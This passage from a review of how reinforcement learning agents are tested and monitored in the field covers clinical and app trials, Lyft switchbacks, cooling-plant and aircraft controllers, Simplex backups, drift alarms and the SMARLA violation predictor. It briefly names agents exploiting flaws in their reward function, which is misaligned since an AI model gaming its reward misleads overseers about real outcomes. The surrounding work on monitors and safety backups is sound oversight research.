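The trial also excluded patients with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, severe infections or planned surgery, whose glucose can be harder to control. Its results support supervised use in patients like those enrolled. If the gate required only non-inferior time in range, the system would pass without good evidence on severe hypoglycaemia, so the gate also needs a separate limit on severe hypoglycaemia and a plan for collecting the missing data.

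Other trials do not fill the gap. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomised trials with between 6 and 149 participants. They rated only the trial by Ying and colleagues as having a low risk of bias. Most of the systems did about as well as existing care, and none of the trials reported severe hypoglycaemia attributable to the system. The trials had 321 participants in total, so even if all of them had used the same system, it could still cause severe hypoglycaemia in almost 1% of patients. Rodrigues and colleagues do not describe any of the systems as a reinforcement learning agent.

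In one of the trials with a clear benefit, a voice assistant helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin at home. They reached a suitable dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 under standard care. The assistant followed rules approved by clinicians and adjusted the dose 7.3 times on average, while clinicians adjusted it 1.6 times. Frequent adjustment probably explains much of the gain, and a nurse with the same rules might have achieved it too, so the benefit depends heavily on what the assistant is compared with.

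### Agents that choose messages

Larger randomised trials of reinforcement learning have been run in settings where a bad decision does little harm. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) compared three groups in a trial of StayWell, a 60-day text-message programme for people with depression or anxiety. The final sample was 1,121 adults. For the adaptive group, an agent chose one of six kinds of tip, or none, and a time of day, to raise the person's daily mood rating. A second group received tips at random, and the control group received none. All three groups answered a daily question about their mood.

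| Group | Fall in depression score | Fall in anxiety score |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3.14 points (27%) | 2.94 points (28%) |
| Random | 2.50 points (23%) | 2.10 points (21%) |
| Control | 2.66 points (24%) | 2.18 points (22%) |

Without a control group, the researchers might have credited the agent with the 27% fall in depression in the adaptive group. But the control group improved almost as much without any tips. The researchers suggest that monitoring one's mood may itself help. People also tend to join such programmes when they feel unusually bad, and many would improve anyway.

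The differences between the groups were not statistically significant for depression (p = 0.23) or anxiety (p = 0.053). The anxiety result was close to the usual threshold of 0.05, so a small benefit is possible. The agent had little data to learn from because it built a separate model for each person, and 60 days allow roughly three tries of each of the about 19 combinations of tip and time.

After these results, the researchers looked for an effect in subgroups. Among 403 people with milder depression at the start, scores fell by 1.18 points more in the adaptive group than in the random group, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 2.26. They conclude that the agent helped these people, but there are good reasons to doubt this:

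- They tested four subgroups, two defined by depression and two by anxiety, and only this one gave a significant result (p = 0.021). If the agent had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such result would be about 19%. A common correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.
- A significant result in mild depression and a non-significant one in severe depression do not show that the agent works better in mild cases. That claim requires a direct test of the difference between the two effects, which the researchers do not report.
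- They chose the subgroups after the main result had disappointed them, when many other divisions were available.

The finding is a reason to run a new trial in people with mild depression, with this comparison as its main outcome, but it would not justify releasing the agent to them.

The randomisation may also have failed. Because of a coding error, 97 people in the adaptive group did not receive the agent's messages as intended, and the researchers removed them. The groups were still almost equal in size afterwards, at 378, 377 and 366. Data on past mental health care exist for all 378 people in the adaptive group but for only 142 in the random group and 196 in the control group. Both facts would be consistent with the researchers recruiting replacements later, although the paper does not mention this. People who joined at different times may differ in ways that random assignment would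 have balanced.

PEARL, a trial of exercise prompts in the Fitbit app, gave its agent far more data. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial enrolled 13,463 people and trained one model on everyone in the agent's group. After a month, that group walked 218 more steps a day than people who received random prompts. At two months, the time set for the main analysis, the group still walked 210 more steps a day than people who received no prompts, but its advantage over random prompts was no longer significant. The main analysis included only 57% of those enrolled, and the researchers registered the trial retrospectively.

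When an agent learns from all participants at once, each person's response can change what it sends to the others, so the participants are not independent tests of the agent. Even with thousands of participants, the trial tests only one run of learning, and a second run might settle on different prompts.

### Interference and switchbacks

Randomising people works badly when they share a resource. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at the ride-hailing company Lyft. Every few seconds, Lyft decides which waiting riders to match with which available drivers. Its new matching agent estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the following hours, and continuously updates the estimate from real trips.

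For example, a driver might expect to earn $90 from the present position. One trip pays $20 and ends downtown, where the driver could expect to earn a further $100. Another also pays $20 but ends in a suburb, where the driver could expect only $70. Ignoring cancellations and discounting, the first trip is worth 20 + 100 − 90 = $30 more than the driver's present prospects, and the second adds nothing. The agent looks further ahead than the old approach did, so it favours the first trip, which also moves the driver to where later riders will need one.

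In an ordinary A/B test, Lyft would use the agent for half of its riders and the old method for the rest. Both groups share the same drivers, so if the agent moves drivers to better places, riders under the old method also find cars more easily, and the test underestimates the benefit.

Interference can also make a test show a benefit that doesn't exist. Suppose 100 riders want a car, only 80 drivers are free, and a new method handles half of the riders. If it takes the nearest drivers for its own riders, it might serve 45 of its 50, leaving cars for 35 of the other 50. The test would show success rates of 90% and 70%, but the city would still serve 80 riders, the same number as if either method handled all of them.

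A switchback experiment avoids this by giving everyone in a region the same policy and alternating policies over time. Azagirre and colleagues illustrate their design with one-hour periods. A random draw decides the policy for one hour, the next hour gets the other policy, and the second week reverses the first week's schedule.

| Period | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, midnight to 1:00 | Old (random draw) | Agent |
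| Monday, 1:00 to 2:00 | Agent | Old |
| Monday, 2:00 to 3:00 | Agent (random draw) | Old |
| Monday, 3:00 to 4:00 | Old | Agent |

With the reversal, each policy runs once in every hour of the week, so a busy Friday evening favours neither. The reversal cannot correct for a concert that takes place in only one of the two weeks, so the team made separate draws for each region.

When the policy changes, drivers are still where the previous policy left them. The agent can move them only by matching them with riders going the right way, and most measures took two to three hours to settle. Lyft therefore discarded data around each switch and needed periods of more than four hours. A week contains 168 one-hour periods but only 42 four-hour periods, so the experiment took much longer to produce a reliable result.

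During the experiment, requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year and introduced the agent in all its regions in 2021. Azagirre and colleagues give these figures without margins of error.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, write that the switchbacks validated the agent's safety as well as its performance. The published results cover service and revenue, not accidents or driver fatigue, so they do not support the claim about safety. Fatigue would also be hard to measure with a switchback, because a driver tired out by one policy may still be on the road when the other takes over. The same applies to any effect that builds up over weeks, such as drivers leaving the platform.

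Medical researchers use a similar design, the crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in random order. Five of the seven insulin trials in the review were crossover trials. One left six weeks between treatments so that the effects of the first could fade. To test an agent that allocates intensive care beds, a hospital would have to switch whole units rather than individual patients, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another.

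### Limited release and stopping rules

A limited release gives a new policy to a small share of users and expands only if the results meet conditions set beforehand. Suppose a service handles a million episodes a day and a new policy causes a serious failure in one of every 10,000. Full release would cause about 100 failures on the first day, while release to 1% of episodes would cause about one, with a 63% chance of at least one. After a week at 1%, that chance would exceed 99.9%. Much rarer failures would not show up until the release was larger.

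A small first release also catches ordinary mistakes. StayWell's team could have enrolled ten people in the adaptive group and checked that they were receiving the agent's messages, which might have exposed the coding error before it affected 97 people. Lyft's first version overlooked some complexities of the marketplace and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases. In a shared system like Lyft's, a release by city is easier to evaluate than a release to 1% of riders, because riders in different cities do not compete for the same drivers.

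A stopping rule fixes in advance which results will end a trial, for one patient or for everyone. In the Shanghai protocol, a glucose reading below 54 or above 360 mg/dL triggered a review by two independent chief physicians. If they disagreed with the system's dose, the patient left the trial and doctors took over the treatment. A coma or ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood) ended the patient's participation at once. The committee could suspend the whole study, but the protocol sets no number of events that would require this.

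People need to check automatic triggers. StayWell's software alerted staff whenever a reply contained certain words associated with harm, such as "die" or "hurt". Of 20 alerts, 19 were false, including one for "San Diego". The other came from a participant who wrote about dying. The lead researcher replied and sent details of crisis lines.

Researchers also have to account for how often they check the results. If they test for a benefit at the 5% level five times during a trial and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. They can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. When testing for harm, a hospital may accept more false alarms, because stopping a safe agent for a week usually does less damage than continuing with a dangerous one.

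Suppose a trial stops if two of the first 20 patients have severe hypoglycaemia. This rule stops the trial 82% of the time if the true rate is 15%, but only 12% of the time if it is 3%, a rate that would still be alarming on an ordinary ward. An agent that keeps learning needs another rule based on its most recent patients, since a long safe record under earlier versions of its policy could hide a sudden deterioration.

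## Field tests on physical systems

An agent that runs a cooling plant, a fusion experiment or a fighter jet can wreck equipment within minutes or seconds, and its developers may have only one machine to test it on. A successful field test shows that the agent can control the machine at least once, with real sensors, delays and wear. It gives much weaker evidence about how often the agent would fail or whether the existing controller would have done as well.

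### Google's data centres

In 2016, Google began using neural networks to recommend cooling settings to its data centre operators, who checked each recommendation and carried it out by hand. The operators learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load over more equipment, but found the work too laborious. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next stage, in which the system acts by itself. Every five minutes, it takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. From the combinations that meet the safety limits, it picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, and the site's own control system applies the settings.

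Operators no longer inspected each action, so the developers needed other protection. They built eight safeguards.

| Safeguard | How it works |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Cloud software checks the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the site's control system checks it again against its own |
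| Constant communication | The cloud software and the plant stay in contact, which should expose a lost connection quickly |
| Continuous monitoring | Software watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | After a violation, the plant goes to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes in the settings |
| Rules and heuristics | Conventional control rules run the plant when the AI is off |
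| Human override | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence |

The on-site check still works if the cloud software has a fault. But both checks can pass a bad action if a sensor they share gives a wrong reading, and neither will stop an action that stays within the limits but slowly wears out a pump. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety.

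When direct control began, the cooling plants used 12% less energy per ton of cooling than in the past. Nine months later, they used about 30% less. The system kept learning over those months as its training data grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples. Gamble and Gao credit the extra data for the improvement.

Their comparison cannot confirm this, because the baseline is the plants' own history. Suppose a plant used 0.60 kW per ton before and 0.42 kW now, a saving of 30%. If milder weather and repaired equipment would have reduced the figure to 0.54 anyway, the system saved only 22%. The published curve also shows a trailing twelve-month average, so if its early points included months before direct control, part of the rise would come from those months dropping out. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the failover activated or operators intervened, which would be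 better evidence about safety than the energy savings.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that an earlier claim that the advisory system had cut cooling energy by 40% drew criticism because it lacked peer review and others could not reproduce it. There is also some doubt about whether the later system counts as reinforcement learning. Rawat excludes it unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. However, a later paper by researchers at DeepMind, Google and the equipment company Trane describes its own core reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres. The labels "predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" overlap here, since a network that predicts the energy use after each action does much the same job as a Q function.

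### Trials against the existing controller

That later paper reports a much better comparison. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent control of the cooling plants at a university campus and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the agent works through four steps:

1. It generates about 100,000 combinations of settings that obey fixed rules agreed with the building's managers.
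2. Several neural networks predict the energy use that would follow each combination, along with 24 quantities that should stay within limits. The spread of their predictions measures the uncertainty.
3. The agent discards a combination if any of these predictions, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeds its limit.
4. It usually picks the combination with the lowest energy use on a pessimistic estimate. Now and then it explores, and uncertainty then counts in an action's favour.

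With a predicted value μ, a spread σ and a limit u, the condition in the third step is

$$\mu + \alpha\,\sigma \le u$$

For example, if the networks predict that the water will peak at 44.2°F with a spread of 0.5°F, and the limit is 45°F, the action passes when α is 1 and fails when α is 2.

In a three-month switchback experiment, the agent and Trane's existing controller ran each plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent cut energy use by 9% on the campus and 13% in the mixed-use building. Trane had improved its controller beforehand, so savings compared with an average plant might be larger.

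The agent and the existing controller sometimes broke the limits, at comparable rates. During the trial, the engineers revised some limits that turned out to be too tight. The agent also retrained every day on the latest data, so the results are for a changing agent with experts at hand to adjust it. Its savings grew over time, and Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes and cooler weather may explain this, but they could not test these separately.

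They also found that a network trained on the old controller's records could predict energy use well while ignoring the settings, because the controller had followed fixed rules and many settings hardly varied. Ordinary accuracy checks would miss this fault, but it made the network useless for choosing between settings. The team therefore tested whether predictions changed sensibly when they altered one setting, for instance by raising or lowering the water temperature target by half a degree.

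*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent trial, in which an agent ran for more than 2,000 hours during 2024 in a commercial data centre in China. The agent learned only from past records and controlled the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms. The operator limited its control at first and approved each expansion, from four of the 11 units in a room to six and then to all of them. The agent reduced the ratio of the units' energy use to the servers' by 14 to 21%, and no temperature exceeded its safety limit.

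The largest savings figure, 21%, comes from the weakest comparison, which set 24 hours under the agent in November against two daytime periods under the old controller in May. In a longer and more convincing test, the agent ran four units for 14 days in June and the old controller ran them for the next 14. The agent used less energy at every level of server load.

A fan's power rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10% cuts its power use by 27%. The agent tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly more, which moves some of the work to the chillers outside the room. Zhan and colleagues expect the chillers' extra energy use to be marginal, but the reported percentages leave it out because the measure counts only the air-cooling units. By the 3/n rule, 2,000 hours without a violation is also compatible with a true rate of about one violation every four weeks.

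The team tested rival methods on a small rig with 22 servers, because any overheating in the data centre was unacceptable. Conservative Q-learning performed poorly on temperature safety there, so its pessimism about unfamiliar actions evidently does not replace a limit on temperature.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) cites the same danger of overheating as a reason to train in a simulator. The field still has few careful trials. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

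### A learned controller with a trusted backup

Google's safeguards follow a general design called the Simplex architecture, a form of run-time assurance. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers safely on critical systems and for updating control software while the system runs (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

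The backup can be much less capable than the agent. An aircraft's backup, for example, might only level the wings and climb. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this arrangement as separating capability from authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but the monitor decides whether they take effect. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup, which is far easier than verifying a large neural network. The design in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires no guarantee from the high-performance controller.

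The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. In a server room, suppose the temperature must stay below 27°C and rises by 0.5°C a minute if the agent cools too little. The monitor checks once a minute, and the backup needs three minutes to stop the rise. With r for the rate of warming, the latest safe switching point is

$$T_{\text{switch}} = T_{\max} - r\,(t_{\text{check}} + t_{\text{backup}}) = 27 - 0.5 \times (1+3) = 25\,^{\circ}\text{C}$$

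If the monitor freezes for five minutes just as the room reaches 25°C, the temperature will be 27.5°C when the backup takes over and will peak at 29°C. The backup works as designed but starts too late. If heavier server use doubles the rate of warming, the backup has to take over at 23°C. A fixed threshold of 25°C would then be unsafe, but with a threshold low enough for every load, the backup would often take control from the agent unnecessarily.

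The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If it returned control at the same threshold that triggers the backup, the agent and the backup could alternate every few minutes. A second, lower threshold prevents this.

The recoverable region is harder to calculate for a machine with many moving parts. Engineers can work out switching conditions in advance, or have a computer predict where the machine could go in the next few moments, if the computer can finish in time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of the recoverable region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. Overestimating the region makes the monitor switch too late, while underestimating it restricts the agent unnecessarily.

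### Fusion plasmas and stratospheric balloons

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. In 2022, Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that an agent had controlled the plasma in a research tokamak in Lausanne. The agent set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator, and its developers froze its policy before the experiments. A conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed control to the agent at a preset time.

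The agent produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas held side by side for 200 milliseconds. It made 2,000 decisions in that time, which was far too short for a person to intervene, so protection had to come from the machine's own systems and from training. Simulated episodes ended with a penalty when the plasma approached certain operating limits, which taught the agent to keep away from them. Losing control of the plasma in a small research machine usually ruins only one experiment, but in a power station it could damage the reactor, so the results from Lausanne do not settle whether such an agent would be acceptable there. In 2024, Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a larger tokamak in San Diego to adjust the heating and the plasma's shape to avoid an instability before it developed.

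Balloons allow much longer tests. Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2020 on an agent for Loon, a company that provided internet access from balloons in the stratosphere. These balloons can control only their altitude, so they steer by finding a height at which the wind blows the right way. The agent learned in a simulator that added random variation to past wind data, and its policy was fixed during flight.

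In a 39-day controlled experiment over the Pacific, the agent kept balloons near their target more of the time than Loon's earlier controller did. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration, because both controllers flew in real stratospheric winds over the same weeks. However, the task was forgiving, since a balloon that drifts off station interrupts a service and operators have hours to respond.

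### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that can imitate other aircraft and accept commands from experimental software. In December 2022, machine-learning agents flew it on 12 test flights, mostly against simulated opponents, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. By September 2023, the total had reached 21, and an agent had flown mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and ended with the aircraft flying nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

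Safety pilots were on board during the dogfights but did not have to take over. Officials did not disclose who won. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have met in about 1.1 seconds if neither had turned, so a pilot's reactions could not be the only protection. The aircraft also has safety trips, which end the agent's control when it exceeds set limits. One of the safety pilots told The Air Current that the team left these trips unchanged and no test carried more risk than an ordinary F-16 flight.

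The agents did not learn during flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* describes how engineers retrained them daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, changing more than 100,000 lines of software over the 21 flights. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, reports that pilots found an agent too aggressive as it closed in for a shot and suggested limiting its closing speed according to distance. Engineers added this limit to its training.

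But frequent retraining makes the flights a poor measure of reliability. No agent here completed 21 flights unchanged and without a takeover, and even an agent that did could have a true takeover rate as high as 13% per flight.

Singletary and colleagues tested a gentler alternative to safety trips on the same aircraft. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a monitor that keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, here a level U-turn. As with the earlier barrier functions, h is positive while the aircraft is within its limits. A second function, h_b, is zero or more once the manoeuvre has reached a state it can hold. The safety of the present state x is then

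$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\min_{0\le \theta\le T} h\big(x_b(\theta)\big),\; h_b\big(x_b(T)\big)\Big\}$$

where x_b(θ) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the manoeuvre and T is its length. If h_I is zero or more, the aircraft can still escape. As h_I approaches zero, the monitor mixes in more of the backup's commands, instead of switching to them all at once.

The radius of the turn shows how early this has to begin. For speed V, bank angle φ and gravity g, it is

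$$R = \frac{V^2}{g\,\tan\varphi}$$

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, an aircraft's turn radius is about 2.4 km. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary must start turning at least that far away. If the monitor triggers the turn one second after that point, the aircraft will cross the boundary by 200 m.

In 14 tests over five flights in September 2024, a pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and acceleration. The monitor kept the aircraft within its altitude and position limits throughout. Acceleration exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the control surfaces lagged behind the commands. Since a human was flying, these tests are evidence about the monitor and not about any learned agent. They are still relevant because a pilot trying to break the limits may be a harder test than an agent with no reason to.

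Agents took on harder tasks in later flights. In 2025, test pilot students flew more than 100 test points with agents trained to evade missiles, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit*. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but doesn't give the number of attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests of stricter rules to keep the aircraft within limits set by its operators. In July, DARPA (2026), the US military's research agency, announced that an agent was flying a converted standard F-16 whose onboard pilot can take control with a switch.

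Planners make such flights safe partly by excluding difficult conditions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a hazard analysis for a formation flight test in which a human flies the aircraft to and from the test range. The planners also set every scenario in advance, keep the aircraft well above the ground and rule out any hostile action. These precautions are sensible for a first flight, but success under them is little evidence of how the agent would handle bad weather, a damaged sensor or an opponent who tries to confuse it.

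### Supervision and unpublished failures

Most of these reports come from the organisations that built or tested the agents, which have little reason to announce a failed trial. Suppose 20 companies each test a cooling agent that saves nothing, and chance differences in weather and load give their results a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the 20 agents will appear to save about 9%. If only that company publishes, readers will see one impressive trial and none of the others. A company can guard against this by registering a trial before it starts, as medical researchers do, and committing to publish the result.

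Expert supervision also makes an agent's record look better than it would in ordinary use. The engineers in the cooling trials revised limits and fixed software as they went, and test pilots are better prepared for a sudden takeover than most operators. A field test report should therefore give the hours under the agent's control, the number of versions tested, and every failover and takeover, with the reason for each.

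A takeover doesn't prove that an accident would have followed, since a cautious supervisor may act early. Engineers can investigate by replaying the moment in simulation without the takeover. Lockheed Martin's engineers recreate flight behaviour in simulation to find faults in their agents. The replay is only as reliable as the simulator, so a takeover should count as a failure until someone finds its cause.

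## Monitoring data and incident reports from agents in use

A field test lasts hours or weeks, with experts at hand, but an agent in regular use may run for years and encounter situations that no test included. Monitoring data help operators notice when something goes wrong and may provide the first evidence of failures too rare for a trial to detect. Incident reports describe the failures that earlier checks missed.

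### What to watch

The table lists what the operators of an insulin agent might record.

| Record | Example | Possible reasons for a change |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Glucose readings, missing laboratory results | A new sensor, a different mix of patients |
| Actions | Average dose, share of doses near the maximum | A faulty update, sicker patients |
| Rewards | Score for glucose readings | Better or worse control, reward gaming |
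| Outcomes | Severe hypoglycaemia, deaths | Harm that the reward does not measure |
| Overrides | Share of doses that doctors reject | Worse advice, new staff |

Operators can detect a missing input within minutes, but a rise in a rare outcome may take months to detect. They therefore need the fast signals as warnings and the slow ones to judge whether patients are worse off. The signals are also more informative together. For example, if rewards rise while outcomes get worse, the agent may be exploiting a flaw in its reward function.

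When an agent keeps learning, its records also have to show which policy made each decision. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) recommends saving every version of the policy, the data behind each update and the probability of each action. Otherwise, an analyst who finds a cluster of bad outcomes cannot tell which version caused them.

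### Unfamiliar inputs and drift

The simplest alarm for unfamiliar inputs checks whether each value lies within its normal range. This misses unusual combinations of normal values. Suppose a patient has two glucose sensors whose readings have a correlation, ρ, of 0.9. If x and y are the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages, a standard measure of how unusual the pair is (the squared Mahalanobis distance) is

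$$D^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 2\rho xy}{1-\rho^2}$$

Suppose the readings from two sensors have a correlation of 0.9. When both readings are 1.5 standard deviations above average, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the average, D², is about 2.4. When one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, D² is 45. If the readings follow a normal distribution, D² exceeds 13.8 for only one pair in 1,000, so the second pair should trigger an alarm even though each reading looks ordinary on its own. One of the sensors is probably faulty.

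For complex inputs such as camera images, engineers can treat disagreement between several networks as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Luo and colleagues used a similar method to measure uncertainty in their cooling agent.

An input's familiarity doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe. If a hospital switches to a faster-acting insulin, for example, the right dose changes, but every glucose reading may still look familiar. The problem would show up only in rewards, outcomes and overrides.

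Drift is a gradual change that no single reading reveals. One common test for it, the cumulative sum chart, adds up small excesses over time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Suppose doctors normally override two of an agent's 100 daily recommendations, and the hospital wants to know if the average rises to five. Then x is the day's number of overrides, and k is 3.5, halfway between two and five. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 6. A single day with five or more overrides is weak evidence of a rise, because one occurs by chance about every 19 days even at the normal rate. If the average has risen to five, S grows by about 1.5 a day, and the alarm sounds after roughly four or five days. A higher limit would cause fewer false alarms but take longer to detect a rise.

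Large data sets create the opposite difficulty, because trivial changes become statistically significant. With 100,000 glucose readings a month and a standard deviation of 50 mg/dL, a shift of 0.5 mg/dL between two months would pass the usual test of significance, though no doctor would act on it. Operators should therefore decide beforehand how large a change must be to matter.

### Predicting unsafe episodes

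A drift test may take days to sound an alarm. SMARLA, a monitor that Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, designed, tries to predict a safety violation while there is still time to prevent it. It works as follows:

1. The researchers run the agent many times in simulation and label each episode safe or unsafe.
2. They group together states in which the agent's Q-values, its estimates of the return from each action, are nearly the same. In one task, this reduces 424,962 states to 1,659 groups.
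3. They train a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict a violation from the groups an episode has passed through.
4. While the agent runs, the monitor updates the predicted probability of a violation at every step. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 50%.

The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated episodes of each task.

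| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Driving a car out of a valley | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Driving on a motorway | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The first two results are impressive, but the motorway task is the closest to a real application. The monitor missed almost a third of the collisions in that task, and about half of its alarms were false. It gave only three steps of warning on average, and as little as one. Using the lower end of the confidence interval instead reduced the false alarms only from 46 to 38. Every episode ran to its end, so the experiments did not test whether intervening after an alarm could have prevented the violations.

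SMARLA works only with Q-learning agents that choose from a fixed set of actions without randomness. Because it relies on the agent's Q-values, it may miss a danger that those values do not reflect. It also needs examples of failure. The motorway monitor learned from 222 unsafe episodes, and an agent good enough for a hospital should produce far fewer. When an episode entered a group of states absent from the training data, the monitor ignored that group. Zolfagharian and colleagues mention stopping the agent instead, which seems safer wherever stopping is itself safe.

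### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a small false-alarm rate adds up. A monitor that checks a patient every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, it will raise one about every three and a half days. On a ward with 30 patients, that is almost nine false alarms a day, and staff may start to ignore all alarms.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but by much less than if the checks were independent, because a loose sensor gives one bad reading after another. With independent checks, the chance of a false alarm would fall to one in a million per check, or about one false alarm every nine and a half years for each patient. The rule also delays every genuine alarm by five minutes.

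As failures become rarer, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. In the pole-balancing task, the monitor SMARLA raised 11 false alarms in 901 safe episodes, a rate of 1.2%. About one episode in ten was unsafe, so 90% of the alarms were correct. If the agent failed in one of 10,000 episodes, the same monitor would raise about 120 false alarms for each correct one.

Whether 120 false alarms are acceptable depends on what each alarm triggers. A delivery robot can slow down unnecessarily that many times with little harm, but handing a plant over to a backup controller as often would waste energy and wear out equipment. Operators can use a sensitive alarm for minor precautions and a stricter one for a shutdown.

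### Looking at the results every day

Operators who monitor outcomes naturally check the latest figures every day, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only for one look at a sample size fixed in advance. As in a randomised trial, repeated looks raise the chance of a false positive above 5%, because the estimate fluctuates as data arrive and each look is another chance to see an extreme value. The chance is about 19% with 10 equally spaced looks and about 37% with 100, and it approaches 100% as the looks continue.

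Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, gives the example of someone who compares two strategies for a game using a friend's past results and finds that their confidence intervals overlap. If that person collects more games because of the overlap and checks again, the number of games depends on the results so far, so the intervals are no longer valid.

Anytime-valid intervals, also called confidence sequences, solve this by being wide enough to contain the true value at every sample size at once, with a probability of 95%. Someone can then look as often as they like and stop whenever they like. For the average of n independent results with standard deviation σ, one such interval is

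$$\bar{x}_n \pm \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(n\rho^2+1)}{n^2\rho^2}\;\ln\frac{\sqrt{n\rho^2+1}}{0.05}}$$

The analyst chooses ρ beforehand, and it determines the sample size at which the interval is most efficient. The table assumes a ρ suited to 1,000 patients and a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, roughly that of time in the target glucose range in the Shanghai insulin trial.

| Patients | Ordinary interval | Anytime-valid interval |
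|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.1 points | ±6.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±1.0 points | ±1.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.3 points | ±0.5 points |

At 1,000 patients, the anytime-valid interval is about one and a half times as wide, so the same precision requires about 2.4 times as many patients. This trade-off is worthwhile for a hospital that would check its results every day anyway, because it can act on poor results as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

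Bongers has extended the method to off-policy evaluation. A hospital could then keep comparing a new policy with the current one on incoming records, and switch once the evidence favours the new one. In a simulated grid game, ordinary intervals became more likely to have missed the true value at some point as data accumulated, while the new intervals stayed within the permitted error rate. The new intervals are only approximately valid, and only for large samples. They also do not correct for unmeasured confounding.

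An average over all the data also responds slowly to a recent change. After 1,000 patients with good results, 50 with bad results barely change the average. Operators therefore need a drift test as well.

### Oralytics and MiWaves

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of monitoring a learning agent in use. It reports every kind of fault the team found in two health apps. In both apps, an agent decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and it kept learning during the trial.

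Oralytics encouraged 79 patients of dental clinics in Los Angeles to brush their teeth well. Each took part for 70 days between September 2023 and July 2024. The reward depended on brushing, which a sensor in the toothbrush measured, and the agent updated its policy weekly. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, who each took part for 30 days in spring 2024. Its reward was their engagement with the app, and the agent updated its policy daily.

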